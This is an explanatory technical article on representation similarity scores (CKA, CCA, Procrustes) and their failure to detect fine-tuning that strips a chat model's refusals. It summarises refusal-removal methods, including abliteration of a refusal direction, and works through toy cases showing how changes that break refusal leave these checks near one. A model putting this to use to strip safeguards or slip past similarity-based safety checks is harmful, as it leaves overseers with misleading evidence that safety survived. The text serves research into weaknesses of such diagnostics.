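# When Representation Similarity Scores Miss Fine-Tuning Changes That Alter Behavior

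## What CKA and canonical correlation measure, and how they are used on fine-tuned models

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are statistical methods for comparing the internal activity of two neural networks. Researchers feed both networks the same inputs, record a chosen layer's outputs for each input, and summarize their similarity in one score, usually between 0 (no match) and 1 (perfect match). Since about 2020, they have often used these scores to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning and see how much each layer changed.

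A model can score as highly similar to its original even when its behavior has changed a great deal. For example, a retrained chatbot could score close to 1 at every layer when compared with the old version, yet help with a crime that the old version declined to help with. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) describes a real case close to this. Kabir and Tiganj removed the refusals of two openly available chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three ways. All three brought the models close to the top of a five-point scale of harmful compliance, which measures how far a model carries out requests that its safety training taught it to refuse. Although the resulting models were about equally harmful, their CKA scores against the originals were quite different. The versions trained by reward stayed closest to the originals and diverged mainly in the later layers, while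 versions trained on example answers drifted much further.

### Layers, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers updates these lists, each layer working on the previous one's output, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. The numbers inside the stack are called activations. BERT base, a 2018 text model used in much of the early work on these scores, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. A chat model with seven or eight billion parameters has roughly 30 layers and 3,500 to 4,100 numbers per token. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers speak of directions, distances and geometry.

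Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with the desired responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Reward-based fine-tuning needs only prompts. The model writes several responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Companies use both methods to teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the same methods can teach models to comply with them. For supervised fine-tuning, Kabir and Tiganj paired harmful prompts with compliant answers. For reward-based fine-tuning, they had a judge model score responses higher the more they violated a safety policy. Their main comparison used only 64 harmful prompts.

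The remaining method, abliteration, involves no training. It uses the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers in activation space. One estimates this direction by taking the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then edits the weights so that the outputs of selected parts of the model have no component along it.

### Linear CKA on four inputs

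Every score in this family is computed from two activation matrices, one for each model. Each matrix holds one layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per dimension. Both models receive the same prompts, called the comparison inputs. Since a prompt has many tokens, researchers usually keep the activations at one token (often the last) or average them across all tokens.

Here is an invented case with four comparison inputs and a layer of only two dimensions.

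| Comparison input | Original, dim. 1 | Original, dim. 2 | Fine-tuned, dim. 1 | Fine-tuned, dim. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Write a poem about rain | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| How do I steal a car? | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Write a threatening letter | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

In the original model, the first dimension separates questions from writing tasks, and the second separates harmless requests from harmful ones. Fine-tuning has scrambled the second dimension and left the first unchanged. If a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the second dimension is negative, the original model refuses to help with the car theft and the threatening letter. The fine-tuned model still refuses to help with the car theft, but it also refuses to write the poem and agrees to write the letter.

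Linear CKA measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one activation matrix match those in another. For each model, it computes the dot product of the rows for every pair of inputs, multiplying the entries dimension by dimension and adding the results. In the original model, the dot product of "bake bread" with itself is 3×3 + 1×1 = 10, and its dot products with the poem, the car theft and the letter are −8, 8 and −10. In the fine-tuned model, the same four values are 10, −10, 8 and −8. Doing this for all four inputs gives each model a four-by-four similarity table.

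We compare the tables by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The "bake bread" row contributes 100 + 80 + 64 + 80 = 324, and so does each of the other rows, for a total of 1,296. Each table multiplied by itself in the same way gives 1,312. Linear CKA is the first total divided by the geometric mean of the two self-products, which is 1,296 / 1,312, or 0.988, even though refusal has gone badly wrong.

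The usual formula yields the same number by a shorter path. Call the original matrix X and the fine-tuned one Y, and write X' for X with its rows and columns exchanged. Then

CKA = ||Y'X||² / (||X'X|| ||Y'Y||),

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries (the Frobenius norm). The matrix Y'X holds the dot products between columns instead of rows. In the toy case it contains one 36 and three zeros, so the numerator is 36² = 1,296. X'X and Y'Y both have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has norm √1,312. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought CKA into the comparison of neural networks, start from this identity: agreement summed over pairs of inputs equals agreement summed over pairs of dimensions.

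"Centered" means that each column's mean is first subtracted from it (in the toy case the means are already zero). A kernel is a function that measures how alike two inputs are, and "linear" means that this function is the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that gives more weight to small distances and found similar results in most experiments. Statisticians had the linear version long before, as the RV coefficient. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the two are identical on centered data.

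### Canonical correlations and Procrustes distance

CCA looks for weighted sums of columns that correlate across the two matrices. It proceeds in steps:

1. Find the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other, and record the correlation.
2. Find the next best pair, with the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same matrix. Continue until the smaller matrix has no dimensions left.
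3. Average the recorded correlations, or their squares.

In practice, CCA computes all the pairs at once with one matrix decomposition. Unlike CKA, it first rescales each matrix so that every direction has the same variance. In the toy case, the first dimensions match perfectly (correlation 1), nothing in the fine-tuned model correlates with the original's harmful-harmless dimension (correlation 0), and the mean correlation is 0.5.

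Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced CCA to the study of deep networks in *SVCCA*. They treat a neuron as the vector of its outputs over all the inputs, and a layer as the subspace its neurons span. Many directions in that subspace have little variance, and they regard these as mostly noise. SVCCA therefore keeps just enough of the top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, to explain 99 percent of the variance, and then runs CCA on those. They showed that 25 directions of a 512-neuron layer in an image classifier gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. That accuracy is an average over ten kinds of picture, so the result doesn't show whether a rarely used behavior depends on the dropped directions.

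With the toy numbers, SVCCA also gives 0.5, because the first dimension holds only 90 percent of the variance and SVCCA keeps the second. If every 3 in the table is replaced by 10, the first dimension holds 400 of the 404 units of variance, just over 99 percent. SVCCA then discards the second dimension of both models before comparing them, and the score is exactly 1.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected to the plain average. They found that many canonical correlations kept changing during training well after performance had settled, which suggested that some matched directions hardly matter. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, weights each correlation by how much of the original activations its direction accounts for. The weight is the sum of the absolute dot products between the matched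 direction's values (scaled to length one) and each neuron's activations. In the toy example, the correlations are 1 and 0 and their weights are 6 and 2, so PWCCA is (6×1 + 2×0) / 8 = 0.75. Because the weights come from only one matrix, swapping the models can change the score.

Procrustes distance is the difference left between two activation matrices after the best rotation of one onto the other. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use the squared form,

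||X||² + ||Y||² − 2||X'Y||\*,

where the starred norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes). They first center both matrices and scale them to size one, so that the result runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. In the toy case it is 2 − 2×36/40 = 0.2. That is a tenth of the range, compared with a loss of about one hundredth under CKA.

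### What each measure disregards

A measure is invariant to a transformation if transforming the activations that way leaves the score unchanged. The properties in this table come from the formulas, the overview by Kornblith and colleagues, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023).

| Measure | Toy result | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
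|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.988 | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | 0.5 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if the same directions survive the cut |
| PWCCA | 0.75 | can change | unchanged | can change |
| Procrustes distance | 0.2 (0 = match) | unchanged | unchanged after scaling to size one | can change |

Rotation here includes reflection and any reordering of the neurons. Invertible linear maps include all of these and can also stretch, shrink and mix directions, provided that another linear map can undo the change. PWCCA is not invariant to rotation because its weights are sums over individual neurons, which rotation can change even though it leaves the correlations the same. Centering also makes all five measures invariant to adding the same vector to every input's activations.

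Researchers mainly disagreed about which of these invariances a measure should have. Raghu and colleagues wanted invariance to every invertible linear map, because such a map need not change what the network computes. If a layer's activations pass through a map and the next layer's weights absorb its inverse, the output stays the same, so two layers that differ in this way seem to carry the same information.

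Kornblith and colleagues accepted that a network's output can stay the same after an invertible linear map is applied to a layer, but rejected the conclusion that a similarity measure should ignore such maps. Their practical objection was that a measure with this invariance becomes meaningless once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are comparison inputs. They also argued that these maps affect training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns. Networks trained from different random starting weights also end up with similar large principal components. Distances between inputs depend mostly on those components and have proved useful in tasks such as image style transfer. A measure that equalizes all directions discards this information. Invariance to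 rotation is easier to justify, because neurons have no natural order, so a measure should be unaffected by at least their reordering, and under common ways of choosing the starting weights, a fixed rotation doesn't change how training tends to go.

Their algebra makes the contrast between the two measures exact. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal components of X, each written as a pattern of values over the inputs and scaled to length one, with variances λ₁, λ₂, … (up to a constant factor). Let v₁, v₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, … be the same for Y. Then, with p the smaller number of dimensions,

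mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between the patterns of one model and those of the other. CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two patterns. In the toy case, CKA gives agreement on the first dimension a weight of 36×36 = 1,296 and agreement on the second a weight of 4×4 = 16. The first weight is 81 times the second, although the raw activations differ only by a factor of three.

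To support their choice, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starts and tested whether each layer of one network scored highest against the corresponding layer of another. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 to 15.1 percent for the variants of CCA and SVCCA and 11.1 percent for PWCCA. In transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models, the measures performed much more similarly. All did better than chance, and CKA with the distance-based kernel and mean squared CCA did slightly better than the rest.

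This is good evidence that CKA can find matching layers in separately trained image networks. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the original, so we already know which layers correspond, and a check on fine-tuning instead has to determine whether some particular, possibly small, difference matters. Weighting large principal components heavily is sensible when matching layers, but the test provides no evidence about whether refusal depends on them. Kornblith and colleagues called measuring similarity an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should focus on, and they noted that other weightings might suit other settings.

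### From image networks to fine-tuned language models

Researchers soon applied these scores to language models. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) used SVCCA, PWCCA and linear CKA on BERT, GPT-2 and several related models, including fine-tuned versions. They found that fine-tuning changed the higher layers more than the lower ones. Based on this, they tried fine-tuning with the bottom layers frozen, which took less time and gave comparable performance.

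Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found a similar pattern using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience related to CKA. It builds a table of similarities between inputs for each model, then correlates the two tables. Fine-tuning on reading comprehension or on judging whether one sentence follows from another changed mainly BERT's top layers, while fine-tuning on grammatical parsing also changed much lower layers. The amount of change measured also depended on the inputs used for the comparison, because activations moved a great deal on text from the task but stayed close to the original model's on other text.

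The fullest early study with CKA is *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, by Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021). They fine-tuned three models (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve language tasks and compared activations at the token that feeds the final classifier, using each task's own validation examples. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers still resembled those of the original model, while the later layers resembled one another but no layer of the original. This suggested that the last few layers added little, so Phang and colleagues tested the models without them. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on restaurant and business reviews had an accuracy of 95.5 percent without its top four layers and 96.1 percent with them. ELECTRA's scores did not show the pattern, and it performed poorly when layers were removed, so its scores were also consistent with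 the effect of removing layers.

In these studies, fine-tuning often changed the similarity score, sometimes dramatically. Some shared features of the studies made this more likely. The models were trained on one task, the inputs came from that task or from ordinary text, and Phang and colleagues examined the token whose representation the task had reshaped. The work also gave the impression that fine-tuning changes models only mildly. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), who used other methods to compare representations in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, concluded that fine-tuning adjusts representations to the task while largely preserving the spatial structure of the data points.

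By 2026 the comparison had become routine. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) calls CKA a standard tool for analyzing how training changes language models, though it credits CKA with a result that Merchant and colleagues obtained with the neuroscience method. *SliceFine* (2025), on fine-tuning small parts of a network, interprets higher CKA to mean that a model has stayed closer to its pretrained version, and infers from high values in the final layer that two of its tasks need only modest adjustments. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) equates high CKA in translation models with preserved geometry, and takes near-perfect scores in early layers as confirmation that fine-tuning largely preserved how the model encodes words.

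Other papers draw more limited conclusions from CKA. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) computes linear CKA at every layer on 150 prompts to locate where fine-tuning changed a model, and finds the largest divergence three layers from the end. The pattern across layers was almost identical with paraphrased prompts and across three training runs (correlations of 0.99), but the paper still treats it as correlational evidence that marks a candidate location without establishing a cause. That caution seems justified, because *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four language models, the layers that fine-tuning changed most were generally not the layers holding the components most responsible for task performance.

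### The inference from score to behavior

In safety work, this practice can lead to two inferences. The first is that a score near one means further training changed little inside the model. The second is that, because little changed inside, the model behaves as before and still refuses what it used to refuse. *SliceFine* and *One Model to Translate Them All?* make the first inference, for purposes unrelated to refusal. Kabir and Tiganj also make it when they describe reward training as largely preserving the model's geometry, but their models comply with nearly everything, so the second inference does not hold for them. They add that CKA is a descriptive diagnostic and cannot by itself establish that safety representations survive.

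The inference is somewhat plausible because a model computes its outputs from its activations. If two models respond differently to the same prompt, their activations must differ in at least one layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the final output step. Klabunde and colleagues make this point in their survey and conclude that when behavior differs substantially, some measure should show a substantial difference in representation, though not necessarily CKA or any other measure chosen beforehand. They warn that representations that seem similar can still produce different outputs, and that a high score may only reflect invariances that are unsuitable for the representations being compared.

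## Mathematical evidence: which changes leave the scores near one

Because these scores are formulas, we can calculate how much a given change to the activations lowers them. Each calculation below alters an original activation matrix X in one way to produce Y, then computes the score between X and Y. Most of the examples use a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B. The calculations show how much the activations can change while a score stays near one, but not whether a change would alter behavior, because that depends on how later layers use the activations.

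### Deleting a direction

Suppose Y is X with one principal component deleted, so that every input keeps its activation except for the part along that direction. Let λ be the variance along the deleted component and s its share of the total variance. The resulting CKA depends only on s and on the participation ratio D, the effective number of directions among which the variance is spread:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

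D is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction, and it equals the number of dimensions when every direction has the same variance. In the toy case, with variances of 36 and 4, D is 1,600 / 1,312, or about 1.2.

In the variance-weighted formula for CKA, each surviving component overlaps completely with its own copy and not at all with the others. If T is the sum of all the squared variances, the numerator is therefore T − λ², and the denominator is √T × √(T − λ²). Since λ is s times the total variance, this simplifies to

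CKA = √(1 − λ²/T) = √(1 − s²D).

If a component has 1 percent of the variance in a layer where D is 10 (a value chosen for illustration), then s²D is 0.001 and CKA is 0.9995, which rounds to 1.00 in a typical results table.

Procrustes similarity is the sum of the singular values of X'Y divided by the product of the Frobenius norms of X and Y. When both matrices are scaled to norm one, the squared Procrustes distance is 2 minus twice this similarity. Deleting the component gives a Procrustes similarity of √(1 − s), or 0.995. If there are more inputs than dimensions, mean CCA is 4,095/4,096, because one of the 4,096 correlations falls from one to zero and the rest stay at one.

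| Share of variance deleted (D = 10) | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999995 | 0.9995 | 0.9998 |
| 1% | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.9998 |
| 5% | 0.987 | 0.975 | 0.9998 |
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.9998 |
| 20% | 0.775 | 0.894 | 0.9998 |

CKA falls more than Procrustes similarity when the share s is above 1/D and less when it is below, so CKA is sensitive to damage to the largest components. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) reports that deleting the leading principal component of a representation lowered its CKA with the original to 0.27. By the formula, that component must have supplied about 93 percent of the sum of squared variances. Mean CCA, which ignores variance, barely changes in any row.

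Small deletions also add up slowly under CKA. When several components are deleted, s² is the sum of their squared shares. Deleting 100 components that each hold 0.1 percent of the variance removes a tenth of the layer's variance, yet CKA is again 0.9995. Procrustes similarity drops to 0.949.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives a closely related result for replacing a component with random noise of the same variance instead of deleting it. With many inputs, the noise hardly overlaps with the original patterns, so the component's term vanishes from the numerator but stays in the denominator. CKA is then about 1 − s²D and Procrustes similarity about 1 − s, so CKA depends on the square of the component's variance and Procrustes similarity on the variance itself. The scrambled toy layer is an example, with 1 − 0.1²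 × 1.22 giving the CKA of 0.988 found earlier. When Cloos, Li and colleagues perturbed components in five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains, the measured scores closely followed the predicted curves.

Cloos and colleagues also started from random numbers and gradually adjusted them to increase their similarity to a real recording. Under CKA, the numbers matched the recording's largest components first and the smaller ones only at much higher scores than under Procrustes. In one data set, monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of dots on a screen. Even when the optimized numbers reached a CKA of almost one, a linear classifier could tell which of the two the animal was attending to less accurately from them than from the real recording. These are brain data, but when Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variances, they got nearly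 the same curves. That suggests the spread of variance explains the result, and one would expect the same in any layer with a few dominant components. Ding and colleagues had earlier deleted components from BERT's activations and found that CKA responded mainly to the top ones.

A refusal direction need not be a principal component, because nothing forces the difference between two averages to line up with the directions of greatest variance. The formula extends to this case. Let w be any direction of length one, let s be the share of variance along it, and let β be the squared length of X'Xw divided by T. Deleting w from the activations gives

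CKA = (1 − β) / √(1 − 2β + s²D).

For a principal component, β equals s²D, which gives the earlier formula. For any other direction with the same share, β is larger and the score is higher, because the direction overlaps with several components and the remaining dimensions still carry part of their patterns. The lowest CKA that deleting a direction with share s can produce at that layer is therefore √(1 − s²D). Later layers receive the altered activations, so their scores may fall further.

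### Adding the same vector to every input

If fine-tuning only adds the same vector to every input's activation, centering removes that vector, so CKA and all the versions of CCA stay at exactly one and Procrustes distance stays at zero, however long the vector is.

Suppose fine-tuning adds 2 to the second dimension for every prompt in the toy case. The values 1, 1, −1 and −1 become 3, 3, 1 and 1. A later layer that triggers a refusal when this dimension is negative no longer triggers one, so the model helps with the car theft and the threatening letter. Every score still indicates a perfect match. Without centering, the CKA formula would give 0.88.

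Centering is reasonable because most layers add a constant to their outputs, and a constant in the next layer can cancel it, so two separately trained networks may differ in these constants but compute the same thing. In a fine-tuned copy, however, the next layer has usually kept nearly the same weights, so it may not cancel a constant shift in its inputs. Such shifts are realistic, since narrow fine-tuning can add a nearly constant vector to a model's activations.

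The deletion formula doesn't depend on the mean either. If every prompt has a value near 50 along some direction, with a spread of 1, deleting that direction removes a large constant signal from the next layer's input. But s depends only on the spread, so the score reflects only the loss of that small variation.

### Shrinking, reversing and enlarging a direction

CCA gives every direction the same variance before comparing representations, so multiplying the values along one direction by any nonzero factor leaves the score unchanged. If a direction shrinks to a thousandth of its former size, mean CCA remains exactly one, even though a next layer with unchanged weights receives a thousandth of the signal from that direction. The score falls only if the factor is exactly zero, and then by 1/4,096.

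The factor can also be negative. Suppose fine-tuning flips the sign of the second toy dimension and changes nothing else. The model now refuses to explain bread or write the poem, but helps with both harmful requests. All the scores, including CKA and Procrustes distance, again indicate a perfect match because the flip is a reflection.

CKA does respond to changes of size, though very unevenly. For a principal component with share s whose values fine-tuning multiplies by c,

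CKA = (1 − s²D + c²s²D) / √(1 − s²D + c⁴s²D).

With s at 1 percent and D at 10, shrinking the component to a tenth of its size gives a CKA of 0.9995, practically the same as deleting it. CKA is 0.996 if the component is doubled, 0.970 if it is tripled, and 0.33 if it is enlarged tenfold. Fine-tuning that greatly amplifies a minor direction is therefore much easier to detect with CKA than fine-tuning that suppresses it, which leaves the score near one.

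SVCCA instead has a hard threshold, dropping the directions that account for the last 1 percent of the variance. Fine-tuning can delete, reverse or scramble everything in those directions, and the score stays at exactly one as long as SVCCA keeps the same top directions. SVCCA can be more sensitive than CKA to changes above the threshold. If it keeps 100 directions and fine-tuning replaces one of them with noise, the mean correlation drops by about 0.01. For a component with 1 percent of the variance and D = 10, CKA would drop by 0.001.

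### Fewer prompts than dimensions

A set of 200 test prompts is small compared with 4,096 dimensions, and this causes a problem of a different kind. After centering, 200 prompts leave room for 199 independent patterns of values. A layer with 4,096 dimensions will normally be able to produce all 199 of them as weighted sums of its columns, and so will a layer of the same width in any other model. CCA can then match every pattern in one matrix with an identical pattern in the other, and all 199 correlations equal one. The result would be the same if a table of random numbers took the place of the fine-tuned model. (Software that divides by 4,096 instead of 199 would report 0.049, again for every pair.)

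Kornblith and colleagues prove the general version. They add rows to X and Y until both matrices are square and invertible. Multiplying the inverse of the enlarged X by the enlarged Y gives an invertible map that turns X into Y. No measure that is invariant to such maps can distinguish X from Y, however it averages the correlations.

SVCCA partly avoids this problem by keeping fewer directions, but unrelated models can still score high. Two unrelated sets of k directions, drawn at random in a 199-dimensional space, have a mean squared correlation of about k/199. If the cut-off keeps 150 directions, unrelated models score about 0.75.

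CKA does not break down completely, but its ordinary version is biased upward. The reason lies in the diagonal of the similarity table, where each input meets itself. Fill two 200 × 4,096 matrices with independent random numbers of variance one. The dot product of any input with itself is then about 4,096 in both tables, while dot products between different inputs scatter around zero, with a typical size of 64. The 200 large diagonal entries agree although the matrices have nothing to do with each other. They contribute 200 × 4,096² to the numerator. The denominator contains the same amount plus 200 × 199 off-diagonal squares of about 4,096 each, so

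CKA ≈ 4,096 / (4,096 + 199) ≈ 0.95.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation from the statistics literature that leads to the same value. This is a worst case for this width, because random numbers spread their variance evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. For normally distributed data with an uneven spread, the estimate is D/(D + n), where n is the number of inputs. With D at 10 and 200 prompts, that is only about 0.05. The bias therefore matters less in a real layer when a few directions dominate its variance.

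The debiased estimator removes the contribution of the diagonal. It sets the diagonal of each similarity table to zero and then centers the remaining entries with a modified formula. If aᵢⱼ is the entry for inputs i and j, rᵢ and rⱼ are the sums of their rows, and t is the sum of the whole table, the new entry is

aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

and the diagonal stays at zero. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary CKA. The result can run from −1 to 1, and unrelated representations score around zero.

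Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices of between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while the debiased version correctly showed no similarity. They then compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 kinds of object. As a control, they shuffled the scans so that each image was paired with the response to a different one. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was close to zero for shuffled scans and small but positive for correctly paired scans from early visual areas. The same control is easy to run on a language model, by comparing each prompt's activation in the original with a different prompt's activation in the fine-tuned model. If that score is also high, the measured similarity does not depend on the two models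 responding alike to the same prompt.

Debiasing corrects for the number of prompts but keeps the variance weighting. On the scrambled toy layer, it lowers the score from 0.988 to 0.979. Debiasing also doesn't make the score sensitive to constant shifts or reversals.

Recording only some of the neurons tends to cause the opposite error, making CKA and CCA scores too low. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that this happens because the principal components of the sample deviate from those of the full population. This is a serious problem in neuroscience, but anyone with access to a language model's weights can record every dimension, so it arises here only if someone samples dimensions to save memory.

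### Moving a small share of the inputs

Fine-tuning may change the activations for only some inputs, such as requests on one subject. Suppose it shifts the activations for a fraction f of the comparison inputs, all by the same vector, along a direction in which no activation had a component before. Let the vector's length equal the root-mean-square distance of the original activations from their mean, which makes the change drastic for the affected inputs.

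The new direction has a variance of f(1 − f) times the layer's original total. Working through the formula gives

CKA ≥ 1 / √(1 + f²(1 − f)²D),

with equality when the moved inputs had nothing in common beforehand. For 1 percent of the inputs and D at 10, CKA is at least 0.9995. The similarity table explains why. The moved inputs become more similar to one another, but if they make up one input in a hundred, pairs of them make up only one entry in ten thousand.

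| Share of inputs moved (D = 10) | Lowest possible CKA |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9995 |
| 10% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.96 |
| 100% | 1 |

The table is symmetric because, after centering, moving nearly all the inputs is the same as moving the few others the opposite way. Replacing the first row's mix of inputs with only harmful prompts would give a score of exactly one, as in the last row, if fine-tuning moves all of those prompts by the same vector. The score is most sensitive to this kind of change when the inputs are an even mixture of affected and unaffected prompts.

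The proportion of harmful prompts also affects how much deleting the refusal direction lowers CKA. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by a fixed distance along that direction. This difference creates variance equal to q(1 − q) times the squared distance, where q is the proportion of harmful prompts. The variance is about 25 times smaller when one prompt in a hundred is harmful than when half are. Because the loss in CKA scales with the square of the variance, the loss from deleting the direction would be roughly 640 times smaller, if all the variance along it comes from this difference and the rest of the layer's variance stays the same.

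The choice of inputs can strongly affect the score, as an experiment on image classifiers shows. In *POUR*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a network forget one of ten classes of picture, which cut its accuracy on that class from 95 percent to below 1 percent. CKA with the original network was 0.23 on pictures of the forgotten class and 0.95 on the others. A network retrained from scratch without the class gave similar scores, 0.26 and 0.97. Comparing the networks on the forgotten class alone revealed the change, so it must have gone beyond a uniform shift, which CKA ignores. Part of the contrast may arise simply because pictures of one class differ from each other in fairly subtle ways, which retraining disturbs more easily than the differences between classes.

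The length of the shift affects CKA even more than the number of inputs shifted. The term f²(1 − f)²D grows with the fourth power of the length, so moving 1 percent of the inputs three times as far can lower CKA to 0.96, and moving them ten times as far can lower it to 0.30. If no later layer uses the new direction, behavior does not change. More generally, a theorem about shifting subsets of inputs implies that CKA can fall without any change in behavior.

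### What a loss of 0.005 amounts to

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered similarity tables, each written out as one long list of numbers. A cosine falls very slowly as the angle grows from zero. If fine-tuning changes the table by 10 percent of its size, at right angles to the original, the score is still 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

Reading the formula backward tells us how large a change each score allows.

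| Linear CKA | Change in the similarity table, relative to its size |
|---|---|
| 0.9995 | 3% |
| 0.995 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 48% |

A CKA of 0.95 may sound like 95 percent agreement, but the tables can differ by a third of their size.

One way to make small differences easier to read is to report the angle itself. Cloos and colleagues use angular CKA, which rescales the angle so that a zero angle scores 1 and a right angle scores 0. A CKA of 0.9995 becomes 0.980, and 0.995 becomes 0.936. But angular CKA is computed from CKA alone, so it contains no further information, and a constant shift still scores exactly one.

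Le and colleagues prove that CKA approaches one as the difference between two sets of activations shrinks toward zero. A fine-tuned model whose activations have hardly changed will therefore score near one, but the calculations above show that many models whose activations have changed a good deal will also score near one.

### Many possible readouts and the one that decides

So far the scores have looked like geometry, with no obvious link to what a model can do with its activations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, supply one. They consider linear readouts, which are weighted sums of a layer's dimensions. A later layer could use such a sum to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their comparison runs as follows:

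1. Choose a target, which assigns a number to each comparison input (such as 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless).
2. For each model separately, find the readout that best reproduces the target, subject to a penalty.
3. Take the dot product of the two models' predictions.
4. Average over random targets in which the numbers for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Linear CKA and mean squared CCA both measure how well two models' readouts agree on average, but they penalize readouts differently. With a penalty on the size of the readout's weights, the normalized average is exactly linear CKA, while with a penalty on the size of the predictions, the average is the mean squared CCA. A readout from a low-variance direction needs large weights, so it contributes little to CKA.

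This is the best theoretical argument for taking the scores seriously. Whatever a linear readout can recover from a layer is easily available to the next layer, so agreement across many readouts is some evidence that the two layers could support the same computations. Harvey and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for Procrustes distance. If it is small, the average difference between the two models' predictions must also be small. The converse holds only if the difference between the similarity tables is concentrated in few directions. Deleting the 100 small components spread the difference over many directions, and CKA stayed at 0.9995 while Procrustes similarity fell to 0.949.

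Refusal, however, may depend on a single readout. In the scrambled toy layer, the two models agree perfectly on the target that separates questions from writing tasks. Their agreement is zero on the target that separates harmless from harmful requests, because the fine-tuned model's best readout predicts zero for every prompt. The average is still 0.988. More generally, a target that follows one principal component contributes a fraction s²D of the original model's average, where s is the component's share of the variance. For a component with 1 percent of the variance and D = 10, that fraction is one part in a thousand. Under CCA, it is one part in 4,096.

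Most of the random targets are also arbitrary labelings of the prompts that no user or developer would care about. Harvey and colleagues point out that one can instead compare the models on a single fixed target, or search for the target on which they agree least. The search is of limited use because readouts from the smallest components produce almost no signal, so the unnormalized worst case is close to zero even when a model is compared with itself. A fixed target, such as harmful versus harmless, avoids this problem if someone knows beforehand which target matters.

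Comparing readouts can still miss a change in behavior, because step 2 fits a new readout to each model, while the model's later layers use their own weights. For the toy layer with the reversed second dimension, a refitted readout separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly by giving that dimension the opposite weight. But the model's next layer still has the old weight, so the model refuses the wrong requests.

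Defining similarity by information instead of geometry still misses some of these changes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar when each contains exactly the same information about the input. The reversed layer still counts as similar, and so does a layer with a constant vector added or a direction shrunk to a thousandth, because each change can be undone exactly. The definition is stricter than CKA about deleting a direction. Even if the direction has very little variance, the representations can count as different when the other dimensions don't carry the same information.

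### The same activations with a different function

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies how representation relates to function in networks simple enough to solve completely. The networks have two layers of weights and no other operations. The first layer, W₁, turns an input x into a hidden activation W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns that into the output W₂W₁x. The paper describes every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible, without assuming anything about how training found it.

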